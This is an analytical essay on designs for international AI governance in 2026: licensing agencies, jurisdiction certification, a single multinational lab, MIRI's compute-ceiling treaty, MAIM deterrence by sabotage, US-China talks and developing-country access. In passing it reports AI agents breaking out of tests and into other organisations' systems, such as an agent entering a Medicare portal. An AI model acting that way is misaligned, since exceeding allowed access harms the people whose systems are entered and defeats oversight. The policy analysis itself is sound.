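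The proposed authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed them, and set security requirements. The founders suggested that tracking compute and energy use could help the authority find these projects. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The founders also suggested a more drastic measure, an agreement to limit how fast the most capable AI could improve each year.

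The essay doesn't specify which countries would have to join, who would rule on a breach, or what would happen to a government that turned the inspectors away. Companies would first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. This is a sensible start, but it postpones the hardest part, which is holding states to the rules.

Altman's more recent request is weaker. At the G7 in June 2026 he asked for an "international forum" that would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis and give nations a place to cooperate (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026)). Such a forum wouldn't inspect anyone. He may still want an agency with inspectors eventually, or he may have concluded that governments will accept only a forum.

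Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separated the jobs that an AI institution might do and sketched four models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help states implement them and possibly monitor whether they comply.
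- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it, including to poorer countries.
- An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, with large amounts of compute and access to advanced models, to work on making AI safe.

Only the Governance Organisation resembles an agency with inspectors. States would join it and apply its standards to developers in their territory. The paper leaves open how much its monitors would see and what would happen after a breach, partly because the standards would be hard to write while the technology was changing so fast. The UN AI Panel now does something close to the Commission's job, so states have so far built the model that requires the least of them.

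### Certifying countries instead of companies

An agency could also avoid inspecting developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead. A government would earn a certificate by having good enough laws and regulators for civilian AI, and would then supervise its own companies. The organisation's auditors would check the regulator's work, roughly as international auditors check how well countries oversee aviation safety.

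The organisation would decide which jurisdictions met the standard, and its members would penalise those that did not. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs for AI development to such jurisdictions. The Financial Action Task Force, which pressures countries to adopt rules against money laundering, works similarly.

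A small country that let developers train any AI model without a licence would fail its audit. Companies there would then struggle to sell software, or even cars designed with that software, to any member, and would have trouble buying chips. The government would probably pass a licensing law fairly quickly, even if it didn't trust the organisation or agree with its aims. This is an advantage over designs that rely on goodwill.

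The threat would work much less well against the United States or China. Other countries would hurt themselves badly by refusing American software, and China is a huge market that makes many of its own chips. The design also covers only civilian AI, so military projects would be exempt. But a large enough group of countries could start without every other country joining, and the two largest economies would at least lose something by staying outside.

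French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested something similar. In November 2026 France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it, promising shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that it lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets. That condition would provide some enforcement, but so far no government has to apply it.

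### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose taking frontier AI development away from companies and single states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Member states would develop the most advanced AI in one secure laboratory, share the benefits, and enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays.

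In principle this removes the race, because a laboratory with no competitors has no reason to skip a safety test, and no member has to fear that another will get the technology first. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority.

The moratorium would still need inspectors to look for secret projects, since a single hidden laboratory would restart the race. The paper deliberately leaves out the moratorium's political feasibility and the rules for enforcing it, so it doesn't settle who would rule that a member had cheated or what would happen to that member. MAGIC is best read as a description of the outcome its supporters want.

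### A halt

The strictest design comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with an explanation of each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stopped AI from becoming more capable until it was safe to continue, though people could keep using existing AI.

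The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train a finished model further. Smaller runs, down to 10²² FLOP, are allowed but monitored. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion fragments of text would take about six times the 10²⁴ limit.

Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in a facility that inspectors could monitor. This limit is very low compared with data centres that hold hundreds of thousands of chips, but it means that anyone cheating with a smaller cluster would make slow progress. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the ceiling.

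Better methods could let developers do more with the same compute, which would undermine the ceiling. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably its most intrusive part, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on.

A technical body would track the chips and check how their owners used them, and the parties would decide how to respond to a suspected breach. They could begin with trade restrictions and sanctions and, as a last resort, use force against a dangerous project, even in a country that had never joined. The UN Charter's ban on force would make an attack on a non-member hard to justify without the Security Council's approval.

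MIRI's team believes the agreement would have been technically sufficient at the time, but concedes that there was no political will for it. The team has thought harder about cheating than anyone else with a proposal, and its proposal shows how much control a reliable halt might require.

### Looser designs from 2026

Politicians proposed far less in 2026. Carney has suggested a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the UN's approach to climate change, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). States would presumably accept general duties first and negotiate precise limits later, as they did for the ozone layer.

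Olara Otunnu, a Ugandan candidate for Secretary-General, proposed a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI, which might include creating safety frameworks (TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*). None of these proposals includes a published list of inspectors' powers.

In the table, "Open" means that the proposal does not settle the point.

| Design | Who joins | What is limited | What inspectors see | Who decides on a breach | What follows |
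|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders | Open | Projects above a threshold of capability or resources | Systems, audits, perhaps compute and energy use | Open | Restrictions on deployment; nothing stated for governments |
| Ho and colleagues' Governance Organisation | States | Advanced AI that falls short of safety standards | Open | Open | Open |
| Trager and colleagues | Jurisdictions that seek a certificate | Civilian AI, through national regulators | The regulators' laws and work | The organisation, by certifying or refusing | Import bans and export controls |
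| Hausenloy and colleagues | States that share a laboratory | All advanced AI development outside the laboratory | Open | Open | Open |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition that the US and China lead | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and dangerous research | Chips and how their owners use them | The parties, on a technical body's evidence | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Call for Control | UN members | Open | Open | Open | States meet when a model crosses a threshold |

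Most of the designs in the table cover in detail what to limit but barely address who decides that a state has cheated. That is usually the power governments are most reluctant to give up, and the penalties depend on it.

### Why the UN's advisers held back in 2024

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in 2023, had already considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). It proposed lighter institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the report with helping to bring about the UN AI Panel and the UN AI Dialogue.

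The advisers held back from recommending an agency mainly because they were unsure how dangerous AI would become. They had met people who expected enormous benefits and people who feared extinction, and said they did not know which future was more likely. But they wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce.

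Supporters can fairly argue that both conditions are closer to being met in 2026. On seriousness, agents have broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems since the advisers wrote. On concentration, two countries have most of the computing power, according to the UN AI Panel's figures.

Grossi objects that AI development is diffuse, and he is probably right that no agency could inspect everyone who uses AI. A finished model is a file that people can copy, and thousands of organisations adapt and use such files. But few organisations have the data centres that frontier training needs, so inspecting the places that train the most capable models would be much more feasible.

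### The danger of a powerful agency

An agency strong enough to stop a superpower's AI project would be frightening if the wrong people controlled it. Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. He was probably defending an American lead, but people without that motive can also worry about such control. MAGIC's laboratory would hold the most capable AI in the world and have no competitor. Anyone who controlled its board or stole its models could gain more power than any government has today. MIRI's inspectors would need to know where nearly all the advanced chips are and what many researchers are doing.

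A less visible danger is that the companies an agency regulates could capture it, because it has to hire people who understand frontier models and most of them work for those companies. Several members of Ho's team, which proposed the four institutional models, worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This doesn't make their ideas wrong, but an agency with similar staff might write rules that suit large developers and exclude new ones. States could capture it too. A government that paid most of the budget or hosted most of the data centres could steer inspectors away from its own projects and towards its rivals'. Inspectors could also pass trade secrets to their home countries.

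The designers try to limit these dangers in different ways. OpenAI's founders would confine the agency's authority to catastrophic risks and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say. They would also exempt everyone below the threshold, which protects small developers but does nothing to stop large ones from capturing the agency.

Trager and colleagues give the organisation the least power over any individual company. It never has to hold a model or enter a laboratory, because national regulators do that work. Its members choose whether to apply the trade bans. A corrupt certification would still do damage, but governments could ignore it. However, the organisation depends on regulators who may want their own companies to win.

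Hausenloy and colleagues rely on joint control and shared benefits. These give states a reason to join but offer weak protection against abuse, because joint boards can split or fall under the influence of their strongest member. The laboratory would also be an obvious target for spies, however good its security.

Supporters also reply, more generally, that power is already concentrated. Guterres said in Barbados that it was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons". On this view the choice is between a few unaccountable companies and an institution that answers at least partly to governments. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doing nothing keeps power dispersed, but it is a better argument for an inspectorate than for MAGIC, which would combine the power of several competing developers in one institution.

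MIRI's draft avoids that last problem because it would bar everyone, including the coalition, from building superintelligence. But the halt is meant to be temporary, so someone must eventually decide that it is safe to resume. If the coalition's leading states make that decision, they will also be well placed to resume first.

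## The case for national control, deterrence and deals between great powers

The United States government opposes any international AI agency. It wants national governments and companies to keep AI safe, and thinks global rules would mostly help its rivals. Some strategists oppose such an agency because they doubt that law can restrain a great power, and they would rely instead on a rival's ability to retaliate. Both views allow for deals between the United States and China, which made a few in 2026.

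### The American case against a global regulator

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the American position to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) reports that he saw no reason to pause AI development or to constrain it with new global structures. He wanted each country to regulate for its own people. *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* (MeriTalk) reports that he cited Washington's work with developers on testing new models and its clearinghouses for fixing software flaws as evidence that it was doing so. "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's word for all AI, including today's.

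The case for national control rests partly on speed. Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, *"US opposes globalist regulation of AI"*, 2026). If a global agency took six months to approve each new model, and China stayed out of the agency or lied to it, American developers with a six-month lead would lose all of it waiting for their first approval.

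Rules may also burden countries that follow them more than countries that don't. An American company that secretly broke a limit would have to worry about lawsuits, journalists and its own employees, while those running a secret project in an authoritarian state would have less to fear. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The American restrictions were not global rules, but the episode shows how limits on one country's models can send customers to another's.

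A global regulator could also give China influence over American companies. If it gave every state one vote, as the UN General Assembly does, countries with no frontier developers could easily outvote the United States and China, which have most of them. China has been courting those countries through WAICO, so an American official could reasonably fear that Beijing would gather votes for rules that hurt American companies most.

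Kratsios also doubts that international bodies know enough to govern AI. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, and he suggested that it share best practices instead. In February he had argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. This is a fair worry about a slow institution, which might write rules for models that are already outdated.

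The argument about speed is strong if China would ignore the rules. It is much weaker if China would accept the same limit and let others check its compliance, because both countries would slow down and the American lead would survive. National regulation also suits the United States better than almost any other country. The US government can regulate a laboratory in California, but the Australian government can't, even when that laboratory's AI agent gets into an Australian government database.

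Trump took a harder line at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements". He then said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it and "won't allow that to happen", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. His words suggest he may want both to keep the United States out of a global regulator and to stop other countries from creating one.

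His government does cooperate with partners it has chosen. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The administration evidently objects less to international commitments in general than to a body that could tell American developers what to do.

### The White House accord

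The clearest example of the American alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
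- A team inside the company checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external auditor is probably the most useful part, because an outsider is more likely than the company to report an embarrassing result. A short voluntary accord is also quick to adopt and easy to revise, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

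The accord does not create a common auditor or require a particular testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but until those standards exist, two companies could pass audits that measure quite different things. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company that ignored it would not break any law.

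If OpenAI had already signed the accord when its agent entered the Medicare portal, the company would have promised to prevent that kind of intrusion. An auditor might have found the weakness in its controls but would have reported to OpenAI's board, and Australia would have had no right to see the findings.

The US government may still do more. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That deadline falls around the beginning of February 2027. The accord is not legislation, but Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would legislate.

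### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Kratsios's argument is about who should make the rules. Strategists who favor deterrence doubt that any rule would hold once a superpower believed its survival was at stake, because nobody could force it to obey. Researchers disagree about how often law changes what powerful states do, but these strategists would rather not depend on it. They want each state to hold back because it fears how its rivals would respond.

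Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied training data. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

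They use "superintelligence" in its older sense, for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The scheme works as follows:

1. One state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, which might let it dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals are in danger whether or not the project goes to plan. If the state controls the AI, it can overpower them. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone.
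3. The rivals therefore prepare to sabotage the project before it succeeds.
4. The leading state knows this, expects its attempt to fail, and decides not to make it.
5. The rivals hold back too, because they face the same threat.

Sabotage could begin covertly. Spies would find out what a project was doing, and then an insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes and then wider hostilities, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

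They also argue that this threat already exists, because a frontier project depends on large data centres that rivals can disrupt fairly easily. Their advice is mostly about making the threat less likely to start a war. States should make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and develop cyber weapons that can disable a project without bombing it. They should also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI, such as translation, so that nobody attacks data centres running the latter.

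The more a government expects to gain from superintelligence, the closer to certain sabotage must be to deter it. Suppose a state would gain 100 units from a successful bid and lose 20 if rivals sabotaged the bid. If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, the bid is worth making when (1 − *p*) × 100 is greater than *p* × 20. To deter the state, rivals therefore need more than about an 83 per cent chance of stopping the bid. If success is worth 1,000 units, they need more than 98 per cent.

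MAIM can be combined with agreements. A state that can credibly threaten a rival's project can offer to leave it alone in return for inspections, and the rival may accept them to avoid an attack. MIRI's draft treaty also allows force as a last resort. The two proposals differ greatly in what they would forbid, but under either, a state might eventually have to attack a data centre.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, so a standing threat to bomb a rival's data centres would probably be unlawful even if nobody carried it out. That would matter to the allies whose help a state might want after an attack, though it may not trouble people who think that law doesn't restrain great powers anyway.

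### What states can see, and what would trigger an attack

Deterrence depends on rivals noticing a bid for AI dominance in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A state may therefore miss a real bid, or mistake a harmless project for one and attack it.

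Defenders can reply that states don't have to rely on satellites alone. A frontier project needs many employees, who talk and can be bribed, and it buys huge amounts of chips and electricity. States could probably find most large projects this way, but not learn how far they had progressed. Hendrycks and colleagues would supplement espionage with inspections. But a rival has to agree to inspections, so deterrence would still require some of the cooperation it was supposed to avoid.

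Spying also complicates laboratory security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories would need enough security to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but not so much that foreign governments couldn't watch and sabotage them. No laboratory would deliberately aim for that level. A company that improved its defences against thieves might make its country's rivals more nervous, and they might attack before the defences were finished.

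States would also have to decide what would trigger an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a state might draw the line at training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability. Even the developer may learn that a model has crossed this line only by testing it, and a foreign government would probably find out later. A limit on compute would be easier to observe, but better training methods can get more ability from the same compute. A ban on letting AI run AI research by itself would target the danger more directly, but a laboratory could cross that line gradually by handing over one task after another.

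MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the scheme is unlikely to provide effective or stable deterrence. It objects to the unclear red lines and also doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress. A corrupted training run may set a laboratory back some months, after which it can start again with better security. The saboteur would then have to succeed repeatedly against a target that had learned from the last attack. The high stakes and uncertainty also make each side's calculations volatile, so a threat that worked one year might fail the next. Still, MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states can't be expected to do nothing while AI development continues without restraint.

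Escalation is the most serious danger. States have mostly sabotaged one another's projects in wartime, and destroying a data centre in peacetime would be a dramatic step for the United States or China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the governments concerned already believe in it. A leader who had never accepted it might treat an attack on a data centre as the start of a war. The paper also predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better hardware and methods will keep changing what a bid for superintelligence requires. But it acknowledges that an AI race without deterrence would also raise the risk of escalation.

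*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the practical choice is whether to add stabilising measures. This is a good answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world where nobody threatens anyone, but it does less to show that the threats would work. If neither side can see the other's progress or tell what would trigger sabotage, clearer threats may make war less likely without making anyone slow down.

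### The US–China AI dialogue

Deals between great powers have practical advantages over global institutions. Because the United States and China have most of the world's computing power, an agreement between them would cover most frontier development without the consent of some 190 other governments. Each could also punish the other for breaking it without waiting for a court, for example by cutting off trade.

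The United States and China started with AI's role in nuclear weapons. Their officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political understanding, with no inspections or penalties. It probably required little of either side, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to an AI, but it established one use of AI that both leaders would publicly reject.

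Trump and Xi went further in procedure, though not in substance, at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

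The two governments gave different accounts of their new vocabulary. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". This disagreement is harmless, but a similar one over what counts as an incident could leave one side waiting for a warning that the other saw no need to send.

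On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about their differences.

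Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Veja. Veja expected the two governments to settle the details of the incident channel in the following days.

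The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

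Bessent's two phrases don't mean the same thing. Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. A rule about any military decision might forbid an AI version of such a gun, while a rule about major actions probably wouldn't. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets that an AI chose is involved, but may have little control.

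Xi's reported words are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it, because Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control and did not mention military decisions. He may well have agreed to more in private. But the only public source for the promise about military decisions is a television interview with Bessent, an American minister, and neither government has pointed to an agreed text defining what the promise covers.

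| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Whether it will produce any commitments |
| Incident channel | A direct channel for serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| Human control | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, according to Xi | Which decisions this covers and how much control a human must have |

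None of this limits how capable a model either country may build. The dialogue also has no inspectors, and no outsider can rule that one side has broken a promise. Supporters of bargains between great powers can reply that the dialogue is only a few months old and that habits of communication usually come before harder agreements. The incident channel could be valuable even without such agreements. If a cooling failure shut down a Chinese data centre, Beijing might suspect American sabotage, and a quick call could stop it from retaliating if it believed the answer.

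The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent argued in his CNBC interview that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between competing with China and the promise about military decisions. He may be right, because a state can compete to build better models and still keep a person in charge of its missiles. A limit on the models themselves would be much harder to reconcile with that competition.

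Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They are likely to spend much of their time on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI or chips and that the two sides might prefer to begin there.

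## The case for equal access, coalitions and existing agencies

A bargain between the United States and China would give some 190 other governments no say. Many of them want international rules for AI, but they would be almost as wary of an agency designed by a few rich countries. China, the most prominent advocate of this view, argues that every state should help write the rules, that the rules should spread the technology, and that security should not be an excuse for excluding countries.

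Others doubt, for more practical reasons, that a single inspectorate would work. They would rather build many smaller arrangements through existing agencies and coalitions of willing states.

### China's argument for access

China's president made the argument at length in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a day after the WAICO agreement was signed. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked for a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the UN. He wanted countries to help the developing world build AI capacity, to avoid "new historical injustice". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", probably referring to American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

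Xi also said that over five years China would provide 5,000 places on training programmes for developing countries and help 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings. It would also work with six regional groups, including the African Union, to develop centres for applying AI.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made a similar case to the Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua, he said that every state has the right to choose the AI products that suit its needs. He objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, partly because rival blocs would adopt incompatible technical standards. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'* quotes him saying that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game".

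The offer is attractive partly because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. A hospital in Nairobi can run one on its own machines, where no foreign supplier can switch it off.

The offer also serves China's own interests. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She still thinks the offer is more appealing than most of China's earlier attempts to lead on technology, because many countries can't afford frontier American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing.

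Chinese companies may not keep releasing open models. Schaefer notes that the rising expense of frontier training gives them a reason to charge for their models, and that open models become more dangerous to release as they become more capable. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies cites media reports that restrictions on access to Chinese open models could be coming. If so, the Nairobi hospital could keep the model it had downloaded but might have no right to the next one.

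### What developing countries want

The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Many speakers from developing countries wanted more say in making the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Kenya wants developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers", and Angola's president asked for an African voice in AI governance, as The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* reports.

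Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, put more of the blame on companies. He accused a handful of them of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its AI Panel, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI.

Some of these governments also support limits on AI. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control. Pakistan, which signed the WAICO agreement, supported calls to slow frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

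Limits on frontier training might harm these countries less than they fear. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade in the right circumstances, according to The Straits Times. The World Bank is far more optimistic but says that countries first need to close gaps in electricity, internet connections and skills. A better model does little for a clinic without reliable power, and existing models could already help that clinic a great deal once it has power. So a government could, without contradiction, support a ceiling on the largest training runs and demand wider access to all models below it.

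### The complaint about two classes of states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is a precedent for the kind of gatekeeping feared in AI. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The five do not have to accept safeguards, though they have let inspectors into some civilian sites.

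In return, the other parties got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) and a vague promise of disarmament talks (Article VI). Critics call this a bad trade because inspectors check whether the countries without weapons keep their promise, but nobody can enforce the promise made by the five nuclear-weapon states. More than fifty years later, nine countries have about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles, according to a research institute's estimate reported in Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, both built nuclear weapons.

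Governments now use similar language about AI. Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council in November 2026 that states must not use security measures to block other countries' access to technology, and that all states keep the right to use it peacefully (Haberler.com's *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*). Fu defended the same right in that debate, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. His position is a little awkward because China is one of the five privileged states under the NPT and would be one of the privileged few in AI too.

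An AI agency could avoid repeating the nuclear arrangement, depending on its design. The agency that OpenAI's founders proposed would almost reverse it, because inspectors would visit only the biggest projects. They would spend most of their time in the United States and China and rarely visit countries without a frontier project.

MIRI's draft treaty treats states less equally than it seems to. Its ceiling on training compute would apply to everyone, but people could keep using existing AI. American and Chinese companies would therefore keep the models they had already trained above the ceiling, and no other country could lawfully build anything similar. The ceiling's start date would act like the cutoff in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Sharing or retiring those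 models would reduce the inequality, but the American and Chinese governments would probably dislike both options.

Trager and colleagues' certification scheme runs the greatest risk of creating two classes of states. A poor country could fail its audit because it couldn't afford enough regulators, and then lose access to chips and export markets. The United States could fail too but suffer much less. Members could reduce this risk by paying to train regulators in poorer countries before any penalties began.

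The complaint is therefore a good reason to reject some designs, but not inspection altogether. States may also accept unequal terms if they gain enough from them. Nearly every country joined the NPT, partly because each wanted to keep its neighbours from getting the bomb. A country with no frontier AI developer would similarly gain from inspections of the countries that have one.

### Who would inspect China's developers?

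The obvious gap in Beijing's proposals is that none would let foreigners inspect a Chinese laboratory. Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but did not propose that anyone outside China check the results. An action plan on AI ethics from the same conference calls on countries to develop approaches suited to their own circumstances, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). If a global framework needs consensus, China can block any inspection clause.

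China mostly answers that it regulates its own companies. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reports that the authorities published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks. Fu told the Security Council that technology giants should accept "regulation by law and oversight by the public". Beijing's interest in safety also seems to be growing. Arcesati notes that the Shanghai speech was Xi's first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI specifically, and Schaefer expects stricter testing before release. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says China currently imposes only modest requirements on general-purpose models.

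Domestic regulation can make Chinese AI safer, but it can't do much to reassure other countries. If the Chinese or American government ran a secret frontier project, its own regulators would be very unlikely to tell other countries about it.

China's defenders can also say that the United States rejects all international controls, so China would be exposing its laboratories and getting nothing back. That is a sensible reason not to open them first, but China could propose inspections that would start only if the United States accepted them too. The offer would make China's commitment to global governance much more believable, and China would lose little if the United States refused.

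### Many arrangements instead of one

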